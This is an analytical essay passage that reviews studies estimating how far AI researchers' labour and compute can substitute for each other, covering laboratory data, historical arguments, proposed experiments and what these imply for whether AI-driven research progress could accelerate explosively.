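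Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and software*, divide the inputs in a way that suits AI better. Their "hardware" is everything that performs physical action, including machines, manual labour and compute. Their "software" is everything that supplies instructions, including human thought and AI. They argue that hardware and software must be complements because all production needs both energy and information, while people and machines can replace each other within each group. If they are right, an ordinary estimate for capital and labour is probably too high for compute and cognitive labour, because some of the capital is computer programs that can do researchers' work. They assume that σ between hardware and software is below one, but they don't estimate it and call its size an open question.

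### Compute and scientists in early deep learning

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, used inputs much closer to AI researchers and compute. They collected data on 151 deep learning models published between 2012 and 2021 for two standard computer vision tasks, classifying images and finding objects in them.

To measure progress, they compared each model's accuracy with that of the models used as baselines at the time. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so they used the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A model that raises accuracy from 75 to 80 per cent moves this ratio from 3 to 4, an improvement of a third.

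Compute, C, is the amount of calculation in the final training run. Scientists' human capital, S, was harder to measure, so Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict a paper's citations and the standing of its journal from its authors' track records. The network had to combine everything it used about the authors into a single number, which became the measure of the team's human capital. On papers the network had not seen, it predicted more than 55 per cent of the variation in these outcomes, at least four times as much as common measures such as past citations.

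The main model is Cobb–Douglas, so it assumes a σ of one:

ln(progress) = year effects + γ ln S + β ln C

The year effects control for the ideas available to everyone at the time. With both tasks combined, 1 per cent more compute was associated with about 0.15 per cent more progress, and 1 per cent more human capital with about 0.28 per cent more. These estimates imply that a laboratory minimising its costs would spend about a third of its budget on compute. The share ranges from 29 to 44 per cent across versions of the model, compared with less than 20 per cent for capital in most US science and engineering.

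These figures imply steeply diminishing returns, even though the model has no ceiling. Taken literally, they imply that a thousandfold rise in human capital with compute fixed would increase progress only about 7-fold. This is not far above the 5-fold ceiling implied by the manufacturing figure, so a σ of one would not by itself guarantee a large speedup.

### Testing σ with a translog approximation

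Besiroglu and colleagues then checked whether a σ of one suited their data. The CES function is awkward to estimate because ρ appears in its exponents, so they replaced it with an approximation that is accurate when σ is close to one. Economists call it a translog function, and it adds one term to the main model:

ln(progress) = year effects + γ ln S + β ln C + ½ργβ(ln S − ln C)²

The new squared term grows as the two inputs become more unbalanced. If compute and scientists are complements, a weak team with a huge amount of compute and a brilliant team with very little should both do worse than the Cobb–Douglas model predicts. If σ is one, the term disappears. An ordinary regression can estimate the term's coefficient, and dividing that coefficient by ½γβ gives ρ.

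Besiroglu and colleagues used a bootstrap to see how much chance affected their estimate of σ. They drew random samples from their data, allowing repeats, and repeated the estimate 10,000 times for each version of the model. They plot the results and describe them as very tightly clustered around one, but don't give an interval for σ. For the tasks with the most data, the estimates were slightly above one.

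This approach has advantages over the manufacturing studies. It does not require data on wages or rental prices, or the assumption that laboratories minimise costs. Compute also varies by more than four orders of magnitude across the models, while the wages in Raval's plot differ by about 50 per cent.

The approximation does not seem to explain the result. It pulls estimates of σ towards one, but with equal weights on the two inputs and a range of compute this wide, a true σ of 0.5 should still be estimated at about 0.6. The formula also requires γ and β to add up to one, but in the main model with both tasks combined, their estimates add up to less than a half. Correcting for that would shrink ρ by more than half and bring σ even closer to one.

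The data are a bigger concern. A score that predicts citations has no natural unit, so a team with twice the score doesn't necessarily supply twice the cognitive labour. That makes an estimate of how easily labour replaces compute hard to interpret.

The compute figures leave out the many smaller runs that researchers use to choose a model's settings. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge this as a source of measurement error, but the bottleneck argument is mostly about those smaller runs. The estimated σ therefore describes how a team's ability trades off against the size of its final training run. If the ratio of trial runs to final runs varies randomly between papers, the error also tends to hide any curvature in the data, which pushes the estimated σ towards one.

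Results for individual teams also may not apply to the whole field. A team with little compute could succeed in 2016 by building on techniques that better-equipped teams had already tested and published. The year effects remove these shared ideas from the comparison, so the estimate cannot show what would happen if everyone's compute stayed fixed. Teams with little compute and mediocre ideas probably published less often, so the small projects in the data may be unusually good. Besiroglu and colleagues suspect a bias in the other direction, because the teams that report their compute may be the ones that used it well.

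Finally, all of these systems predate ChatGPT. Besiroglu and colleagues could reasonably assume that researchers shared their methods openly, but the companies that now lead the field share much less. The study deserves credit for estimating σ with compute as an input, but it is weak evidence that σ is one in a frontier laboratory today.

### Research since 2022

The work by Thompson and his colleagues later appeared in *Research Policy*, and Research Professional News (2024) reported its conclusion that AI could make R&D much more efficient. Later studies of research have mostly assumed a value of σ. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a Cobb–Douglas function (σ = 1) for technological research in general, with a weight of 0.7 on cognitive labour and 0.3 on physical labour and capital. A thousandfold rise in cognitive labour then multiplies research effort by 126.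 With the same weights and Growiec, McAdam and Mućk's σ of 0.79, it would multiply research effort by about 28.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) also chose Cobb–Douglas, but compared its predictions with several decades of data. The inputs are the total stock of US computing power and the number of people in relevant occupations. The paper sets compute's share at 0.20, based on the fraction of R&D organisations' output that does not go to employees. At that share, five doublings of compute produce one doubling of output. This fits the data well, since compute doubled about every two years, and papers and patents about every ten.

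This does not rule out a low σ. Over twenty years, compute grows about a thousandfold. If the number of researchers stayed the same, this would raise output 4-fold under Cobb–Douglas, but only 1.6-fold with a σ of 0.7 and the same starting share, because researchers would become the bottleneck. But growth in the number of researchers, or in what each of them can do, could make up the difference. The compute series is also a poor guide to AI research. It covers all US computing and rests on the assumption that AI's share never changed, although Nvidia's revenue rose from 1 per cent of US investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18 per cent in 2022, as Douglas and Verstyuk themselves point out.

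Whitfill and Wu have tried to estimate σ inside AI companies, using data from four laboratories. They get 2.58 or −0.10, depending on how they measure compute.

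## Estimates from four AI laboratories

Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu used this change to estimate σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, applying the same cost-minimisation equation that economists use for factories.

The data start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek, and all end in 2024. These periods give 25 yearly observations, but the regressions have 27. The companies publish few of the necessary figures, so Whitfill and Wu pieced them together.

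| Variable | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | PitchBook, a business database | Researchers are a constant share of staff |
| Pay | Company accounts for DeepMind to 2023 and OpenAI for 2016–2018; otherwise job advertisements, salary websites and news reports | Salary is 40 per cent of total pay |
| Price of compute | Rental prices of the chips each company probably used, per unit of calculation | Renting costs about as much as owning |
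| Training compute | Outside estimates for each released model, added up by year | A year without a major release repeats the previous year's figure |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | The fraction is the same for every company and year |

Because the equation uses logarithms, an error of constant proportion does not affect the estimate of σ. If researchers were always 60 per cent of staff, for example, counting everyone would change only the constant. But researchers probably became a smaller share of OpenAI's staff as it grew from a small non-profit laboratory in 2016 into a large consumer business by 2024. Research compute per researcher would then have grown faster than the data show, which would make the estimate of σ too low.

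Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that research compute is their weakest variable. The fraction of one third comes from a news report that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI points out that the $1 billion is an accounting figure spread over several years, and that outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates research from training.

The method also gives strangely small totals. For 2024, it implies that OpenAI's research compute was worth about $30 million. Whitfill responded to this criticism by saying that the estimate of σ would still be right if the true total were always the same multiple of the estimated total, or at least if the multiple didn't vary with relative prices. He agreed that the discrepancy should make people less confident in the results.

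### Two versions of the input

With raw compute as the input, the estimated σ is 2.58 (ρ = 0.61). Each doubling of pay relative to the price of compute went with a six-fold rise in research compute per employee. If this estimate is right, compute and cognitive labour are strong substitutes, and a fixed amount of compute would not put a ceiling on research output.

The standard error is 0.34, but it comes from a method that is reliable only with many companies, and the data cover four. Whitfill and Wu also calculated a standard error about twice as large, which allows for their doubts about the data. Even with that larger error, σ would be significantly above one.

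The other version starts from the idea that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. A technique that works in a tiny model may fail in a huge one, so a laboratory that trains bigger models may need bigger experiments to learn anything. The input is then the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

E = x × K/T

Here K is research compute, T is training compute, and x allows for experiments smaller than a full training run. If a thousandth of the compute is enough, x is 1,000. Each experiment costs rT/x, where r is the price of compute. Putting this into the cost-minimisation equation gives

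ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T

Whitfill and Wu take the coefficient on ln(w/r) as σ and get −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

### How the same data give opposite answers

Both results reflect a fall in wages as a share of research spending in the data. Raw compute became cheaper relative to labour, and companies devoted more of their budgets to it, as they would if the two inputs were substitutes. But training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to labour. Spending a growing share on an input whose relative price is rising is a sign of complements.

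An invented example shows how much the estimate of σ depends on the research compute figures. In it, pay stays constant, the price of compute falls to a tenth, training runs become 1,000 times larger and staff numbers rise tenfold, so a near-frontier experiment costs 100 times as much as before. The table gives the σ that each version would produce for different amounts of growth in research compute.

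| Growth in research compute | Number of near-frontier experiments | σ with raw compute | σ with experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | falls to a hundredth | 0 | 1.5 |
| 100-fold | falls to a tenth | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000-fold | unchanged | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10,000-fold | rises tenfold | 3 | 0 |

The two estimates are always on opposite sides of 1, unless both equal 1. As long as compute gets cheaper while experiments get more expensive, one version will imply that researchers and compute are substitutes and the other that they are complements, whatever the companies do.

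Setting research compute at a third of training compute puts every company in the third row. The number of near-frontier experiments never changes, because E is always x/3. Whitfill and Wu mention this in a footnote and warn that it could make the experiments estimate badly wrong.

It also makes the regression close to mechanical. If K is always T/3, then

ln(K/L) = ln T − ln L − ln 3

Training compute is now on both sides of the equation, so the regression can account for it perfectly and only the number of employees is left to explain. The estimated σ is exactly what we would get by regressing the logarithm of the number of employees on ln(w/r) and ln T and reversing the sign of the first coefficient. So −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, companies had about 0.1 per cent more employees when relative pay was 1 per cent higher. That has little to do with whether researchers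 can replace experiments, because the number of experiments doesn't vary in the data.

The regression explains 98 per cent of the variation in compute per employee, but this is also largely because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

Whitfill and Wu argue against the raw-compute version because, if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change σ, yet σ falls from 2.58 to −0.10. This test would be useful if they had measured research compute separately, but they calculated it from training compute, so σ would probably have fallen whichever version was true.

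Later evidence makes a constant fraction look unlikely. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs that produced released models took 9.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. All other research and development therefore cost about 9 times as much as the final runs at OpenAI, 7 times as much at Z.ai and 3 times as much at MiniMax. These ratios would probably be lower if measured in calculations instead of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

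A change in the ratio would bias the estimate of σ, but a constant ratio of 9 instead of one third would not. The ratio would have to have fallen by a factor of about 38 for every tenfold rise in relative pay to reduce the raw-compute estimate from 2.58 to 1. The experiments estimate is much more sensitive to such changes. In the invented example, a tenfold fall in the ratio is enough to move it from complements to the boundary with substitutes.

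### Other samples and an instrument

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
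| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local pay as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They left out 2024 because AI systems may already have been doing some of the research by then, but leaving it out changed the estimates little. Using only data from 2020 onwards had a larger effect. The raw-compute estimate was no longer significantly above one, and the experiments estimate moved further into the range that the model rules out.

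The DeepMind results use the best pay data, but they rest on 11 observations of one company over a decade when almost everything was changing. The full sample has the same problem because the regressions allow for permanent differences between companies but not for changes that affected all of them in the same year. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from trends over time, and improvements in technology can produce the same trends as substitution. Raval avoided this problem by comparing plants in a single year. That would reveal little here because there are only four companies and chip prices are similar everywhere.

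If the true σ were 0.5, technical change could account for the raw-compute regression's estimate only if the productivity of labour rose by about 4.2 per cent relative to that of compute for each 1 per cent rise in relative pay. That seems like a lot, but a need for ever larger experiments would have much the same effect, because each unit of compute would provide a smaller fraction of a useful experiment. In the invented example, this need alone gives a figure of about 3.

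The instrument addresses the narrower problem that researchers who become better at using compute may earn more and also use more of it, which would look like a response to prices. Whitfill and Wu predicted each company's relative pay from the general level of pay for skilled workers nearby, converted at exchange rates. They argue that local pay is unlikely to affect how AI research works except through the cost of labour.

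The estimates barely change, but this is less reassuring than it would be in a study of factories. Local pay and compute per employee both tend to rise over time, so the instrument may largely reproduce the same trends. It also predicts relative pay rather weakly when the regression includes training compute. The usual measure of its strength is then 9.9, just below the conventional minimum of 10, compared with 125 in the raw-compute version.

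The method also assumes that companies can freely choose the cheapest mix of inputs. One reader guessed that Anthropic would gain much more from doubling its researchers than from doubling its chips, yet the company spends more on chips. Whitfill agreed that the costs of hiring quickly, or bulk discounts on chips, could bias the estimate of σ if they changed over time. For example, if companies in recent years could buy chips faster than they could recruit, they would have ended up with more compute per researcher than they wanted, and the raw-compute estimate would be too high.

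### Allowing for better algorithms

The estimate of 0.89 (standard error 0.10) is the only one that moves the raw-compute version from substitutes to complements. The main regression measures compute in calculations, but better algorithms let researchers achieve more with each calculation. After Davidson raised this point with Whitfill and Wu, Whitfill obtained the 0.89 estimate by assuming that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months and treating this as a further fall in the price of compute.

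With σ at 0.89 and α at 0.5, there would be a ceiling of roughly 300. Whitfill and Wu list this estimate of σ among their robustness checks and call it qualitatively similar to their main result, even though it is below one and their main estimate is above one.

However, the adjustment seems to leave out half of the effect. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, each unit of useful compute costs a tenth as much, but every chip also supplies ten times as much of it. Writing A for the efficiency of algorithms, the full equation is

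ln(AK/L) = constant + σ ln(wA/r)

Whitfill's version includes A in the price on the right but not in the quantity on the left.

In the invented example, research compute per employee rises 100-fold while the price of compute falls to a tenth, so σ is 2. If algorithms also become ten times as efficient, the price of useful compute falls to a hundredth and useful compute per employee rises 1,000-fold, so σ is 1.5. Adjusting the price but not the quantity would wrongly give a σ of 1.

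Better algorithms don't change how much the companies spent on chips and salaries. Compute's share of spending rose while its price fell, and adjusting for algorithms makes that fall larger. The full adjustment should therefore bring σ closer to one, but not below it. If all the series followed steady trends, the two published estimates of 2.58 and 0.89 would imply a corrected σ of about 1.5.

The assumed rate of progress is uncertain too. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain may come from better data, or from a few changes that help more in larger training runs. If so, small experiments benefited less than the assumed rate implies, and the corrected σ would be closer to 2.58.

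This means that 0.89 is not good evidence that researchers and compute are complements, though the raw-compute estimate still has its other problems. The experiments version is not affected, because better algorithms improve research compute and training compute by the same factor, which cancels out of E.

Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs grow. Tadepalli cites the paper for the possibility that experimental compute is a strong complement to labour, which is only one of the two answers the paper gives. In a later essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill also describe the data behind the debate as shaky.

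### The conditions for an explosion

In Whitfill and Wu's growth equation, dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ, the conditions for an explosion depend on σ because σ determines how research effort, F, changes as algorithms, A, improve once AI systems can fully replace human researchers. F levels off if σ is below one, grows as A^(1 − α) if σ is one, and eventually grows in proportion to A if σ is above one.

Growth is explosive if the combined exponent on A is above one, because each doubling of A then takes less time than the one before. Each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last if the exponent is 1.1, and about 7 per cent more if it is 0.9.

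The middle column below gives Whitfill and Wu's conditions. The last column gives the conditions that apply if better algorithms also let the same chips run proportionally more experiments.

| σ | Experiments limited by fixed compute | Better algorithms also multiply experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Below one | φ > 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| One | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Above one | φ + λ > 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

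Suppose φ is 0.3, λ is 0.8 and α is 0.5. In the middle column, the combined exponent is 0.3 when σ is below one, 0.7 when σ is one and 1.1 when σ is above one, so only the last leads to an explosion. In the right-hand column, the combined exponent is 1.1 in every row.

The right-hand column comes from Davidson's objection. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs double, so F doubles whatever the value of σ, and compute is no longer a fixed input.

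Whitfill accepted the point and said it changed his view. He also worked out that if experiments and AI researchers become more efficient at different rates and σ is below one, whichever improves more slowly eventually limits progress. An explosion then requires φ + λ to be above one for both, unless φ for AI researchers is above one by itself, which he and Wu consider implausible.

The objection fails if useful experiments have to scale with the largest models. A twofold improvement in algorithms then makes the frontier model more capable too, and an experiment of the same relative size needs as much physical compute as before. Davidson replied that a laboratory could stop pursuing more capable models for a while and train models of the same capability with less and less compute, so experiments would again need less compute. The dispute over near-frontier experiments therefore affects both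 the estimate of σ and how much σ matters.

### Greenblatt's argument from history

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used much longer trends to argue against a low σ. He estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, while human labour in frontier AI research grew by only three or four. These are rough guesses, but the gap is large enough that moderate errors don't matter.

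The CES function is symmetric, so a low σ limits the gains from extra compute as well as those from extra labour. Greenblatt considers two cases and finds the result unbelievable in both. If the two inputs were roughly balanced in 2012, compute should now be so abundant relative to researchers that adding more is nearly useless. If they are balanced today, compute must have been so scarce in 2012 that extra researchers would have achieved almost nothing.

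A low σ also implies that companies should spend a smaller share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper. The next table assumes that compute was half of research spending in 2012 and that compute per unit of labour then rose by 4.5 orders of magnitude, the middle of Greenblatt's range.

| σ | ρ | Compute's share of research spending after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.003% |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 1.2% |
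| 0.83 | −0.2 | 11% |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 26% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |

Compute's actual share is much higher than a σ of 0.7 would predict. Reported figures for OpenAI in 2024 put research compute at 59 per cent of combined spending on research compute and salaries. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's R&D compute in 2025, including training, at $4.1 billion out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. Another $2.7 billion went on running models for users. Even if Anthropic had spent all the rest on researchers, compute would have been 59 per cent of its research spending. Compute's share in 2012 was probably well below half, since AlexNet ran on two gaming graphics cards. The share has therefore probably risen, which is even harder to reconcile with a low σ.

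Biased technical change could explain the pattern, as it can in manufacturing, but keeping compute's share constant at a σ of 0.7 would require each researcher's productivity to have risen about 30,000-fold relative to that of each unit of compute. Better programming tools can't plausibly account for so large a rise, especially since better algorithms were also making compute more productive.

Greenblatt added a less persuasive thought experiment about a world with today's compute but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical employee. Someone there could use a ρ of −0.4 to conclude that unlimited superintelligent labour would make progress only a few times faster, yet our world is already far ahead of Bob's.

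The argument wrongly gives Bob's world the same α as today's. Davidson replied that labour would be the overwhelming bottleneck there, whereas today's laboratories clearly want both more researchers and more compute. If Bob supplies a ten-thousandth of today's labour, the same function gives compute a share of only about 2.5 per cent in his world, and the ceiling measured from his starting point is more than 10,000. The formula is therefore consistent with both worlds. The historical argument is stronger because it concerns spending that companies actually chose.

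Davidson called Greenblatt's core argument compelling as an objection to the simple CES function with raw compute as an input. It made him more confident that ρ is above −0.2 in that version. The argument is a better basis for his range than the intuition about the ceiling, because it rests on what happened as the ratio of inputs changed by several orders of magnitude.

Davidson cautioned that the argument is much weaker if the input is the number of near-frontier experiments. If such an experiment uses 1 per cent of the compute of the largest training run, a company with ten times that run's compute can run 1,000 of them. Training runs have grown along with total compute, so this number has not risen by many orders of magnitude. Davidson guessed that it had stayed about the same or fallen somewhat over the past decade, while cognitive labour had grown perhaps 100-fold, or tenfold after allowing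 for duplicated effort and less able recruits.

A tenfold rise in labour is compatible with a fairly low σ. If ρ is −0.4 and labour and compute start out equally important, the rise reduces the effect of another 1 per cent of labour on output from 0.5 to 0.28 per cent. Experiments become more of a bottleneck, but extra researchers still help. Rising spending on compute is also no longer puzzling, because a company has to buy much more compute just to keep running the same number of near-frontier experiments.

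In the original note for Forethought, Davidson had also used historical evidence against this version. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen. If these experiments were a serious bottleneck, he argued, progress in algorithms should have slowed over the past ten years, but it did not.

But fewer experiments worldwide need not mean fewer at each leading company. A laboratory whose largest run grows from $1 million to $100 million can still afford 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of that run, if it keeps spending half as much on experiments as on the run. The number of researchers was also growing, which could have offset a modest fall in experiments. So the history is strong evidence against a low σ for raw compute, but much weaker evidence about near-frontier experiments, which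 nobody has measured over time.

Even for raw compute, the evidence covers only one direction of change. Between 2012 and 2025 compute became abundant relative to labour, whereas in a software intelligence explosion labour would become abundant relative to compute. Applying the evidence to that case relies on the symmetry of the CES function. Greenblatt himself thinks a different formula is somewhat plausible, in which more compute always speeds up progress but the gains from extra labour eventually run out. Such a formula would fit the past decade and still limit how fast progress could go with a fixed stock of chips.

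## Laboratory records and proposed experiments

AI companies that make good progress raise more money, and they spend it on both researchers and chips. Their past spending is therefore weak evidence of how much each input contributed. To measure ρ directly, economists need a change in labour or compute that research success did not cause. A delayed shipment of chips might provide one, if the delay was unrelated to how the research was going. Changing the inputs on purpose would be more reliable.

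### Changing the inputs on purpose

Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much software innovation each group achieves. If a laboratory gave some teams a tenth or a hundredth of the usual compute, the CES formula with α at 0.5 would predict the following output, relative to a similar team with a full budget.

| Compute budget | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
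|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 32% | 24% | 18% |
| A hundredth | 10% | 3.9% | 2.0% |

Small cuts would mainly reveal α, while ρ could be estimated from how much faster output fell as the cuts got larger. The cuts would also raise the ratio of labour to compute, a change missing from the historical evidence. Cutting a team's compute to a hundredth raises this ratio as much as increasing a laboratory's labour 100-fold on a fixed stock of chips.

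A short trial would probably underestimate σ, because teams used to plentiful compute need time to find methods that use less of it. Teams with small compute budgets might also develop ideas that work only in small models.

Ho and Whitfill's second proposal addresses that last problem. Researchers would take algorithms that work in small training runs and test them in progressively larger ones. If the gains carry over, small experiments can replace large ones and raw compute is a reasonable choice for K, but if they shrink, the number of near-frontier experiments is a better choice. The tests would help decide between the two versions of Whitfill and Wu's regression, which give opposite results.

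Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better data. Existing studies analyse published models, whose developers changed data and algorithms together, but an experiment could change them one at a time. If better data explain most of the progress, they would consider an explosion less likely, although AI systems may be able to improve data too.

They don't expect experiments to settle the debate. Testing whether an idea works at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which very few organisations can afford.

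Cunningham and colleagues also suggest randomly allocating different amounts of both labour and compute, but they note that this would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI systems as the labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

In principle, the three answers are enough to estimate ρ. If ρ is zero, the gain from doubling both inputs equals the two separate gains multiplied together. If ρ is negative, the joint gain is larger than that product. But doubling is too small a change to reveal much about ρ. With α at 0.5, twice the researchers would raise output by 41 per cent at ρ = 0, 38 per cent at −0.4 and 33 per cent at −1, and few managers could tell these apart. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the cases better, but managers would have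 to imagine something they have never seen.

Self-reports can also be poorly calibrated. In its review of a risk report by Anthropic, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys about AI's effect on research.

The closest thing to a trial so far is a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors to the same project spend roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent of speed-up, according to interviews with them. Cunningham and colleagues write that the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but that progress roughly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

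This result is a reason not to assume that extra AI labour keeps producing gains. It does not measure ρ, because the cost combined the agents' computation with the experiments they ran. The agents may have run out of ideas rather than compute. The results also come from a single run. Repeating the trial with separate limits on the agents' computation and on their experiments would come much closer to measuring ρ.

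### How strong the feedback is now

ρ is one part of a larger question, which is whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come faster. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for progress to keep accelerating without extra people or chips as a product of three elasticities:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capabilities) × (response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

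They set the first elasticity to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year. For the third, they measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Each 1 per cent improvement in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so the third elasticity is 6.5. The condition then holds if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

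The middle term is the least certain. Cunningham and colleagues got a rough value from a survey in which Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. The models had improved by about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was unclear, so the gain was about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, which would put the true gain further below 15 per cent, but they also think the gain per point has been rising.

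Newer figures are larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in the autumn of 2026, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. That was double what they reported a few months earlier with a previous model. Averaged since early 2025, a 12-fold gain meets the threshold of 15 per cent per point only if the internal model is at most 16 points ahead of the starting model, and it is probably further ahead. The latest doubling, however, would meet the threshold if the new model was less than about 4.5 points better than the previous one.

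Taken at face value, this suggests that the feedback may recently have become strong enough. But the answers came from informal polls and interviews, and the threshold applies to research effort as a whole, not to labour alone. If effort rises by half as much as labour in percentage terms, each point has to raise effective labour by around 30 per cent. The required rise depends on ρ. If ρ is −0.4, then after a tenfold rise in labour with compute fixed, each further point has to raise effective labour by around 55 per cent.

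Better data would help a great deal in estimating ρ. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much AI companies spend running AI systems for their own research. They also ask for data on the growth of experimental compute, the number of researchers rather than all employees, and the training compute of models released since 2024. In a METR note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham say their calibration is very loose and only a first draft, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

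### A model in which ideas stretch the compute

The CES formula compares amounts of labour and compute at one moment. An alternative is to ask how much each new idea increases what a fixed stock of chips can do. In the notation used earlier,

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × (A^γ K)^a × (A^δ L)^b

Here γ is how strongly better software raises the experimental value of each chip, and δ is how strongly it raises the effectiveness of AI researchers. The exponents a and b are the weights on compute and labour. If physical compute is fixed and all the researchers are AI systems running on it, K and L are both constants. Progress then accelerates without limit if

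φ + aγ + bδ > 1

If φ is 0.3, a and b are both 0.4, and γ and δ are both 1, the left side is 1.1. Lowering γ to 0.5 reduces the left side to 0.9, and the explosion is not sustained.

This model still assumes that ρ is zero, because it multiplies the two inputs together (the Cobb–Douglas case). Whitfill worked out that if ρ is negative, the input that improves more slowly sets the limit. The left side then falls from 0.9 to 0.7 when γ is 0.5, but stays at 1.1 when γ and δ are both 1.

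δ is hard to estimate because it has no historical equivalent. In other fields, discoveries don't make the researchers themselves more capable. γ is also uncertain, because past improvements often favoured large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which algorithms stop helping unless training compute keeps growing.

They also suggest why the past may be a poor guide. While compute was growing quickly, companies had little reason to look for algorithms that work well with small amounts of it. A long shortage would give them a reason, much as high wages encourage manufacturers to look for ways to use less labor.

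Ho and Whitfill describe another use of the CES function, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell. It combines research effort with the current quality of software, instead of labour with compute. If ρ is negative in this version, even an enormous workforce cannot improve software all at once, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The usual formula leaves out this limit, but Trammell's version is harder to estimate.

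### What the 2026 records seem to imply

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how AI affects their research. Anthropic rates its research and development (R&D) tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises.

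METR then spent eleven weeks inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a central estimate of 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

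Putting these figures into the CES formula produces an apparent match between laboratories and factories, which would be an important result, but the match depends on assumptions that don't hold. If effective labour rose tenfold, compute stayed fixed and α was 0.5, Cobb–Douglas would predict a 3.2-fold speed-up. A speed-up of less than twofold would require a ρ below about −0.8 (a σ below 0.56), which is within the range that the evidence on capital and labour best supports.

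Nobody knows how much effective labour has risen. The table treats each of four figures from Anthropic as a measure of that rise, and gives the ρ that would fit each of three possible speed-ups.

| Figure used for the rise in labour | Rise | ρ if speed-up is 1.3 | ρ if speed-up is 2 | ρ if speed-up is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' median estimate of their extra output, March 2026 | 4-fold | −2.5 | 0 | impossible |
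| Staff estimates of productivity, autumn 2026 | 12-fold | −2.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Code per engineer, third quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 45-fold | −2.6 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Value of Claude's internal use, January to September 2026 | 250-fold | −2.6 | −1.0 | −0.6 |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which warns that the true gain was probably somewhat lower. The last two are from a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as reported by Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Both are minimums, and neither measures research labour well. Anthropic says that lines of code overstate productivity, and the usage figure covers the whole company, including sales and operations.

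The size of the speed-up is nearly as uncertain. METR's central figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, and Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* also reports METR's cautions that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

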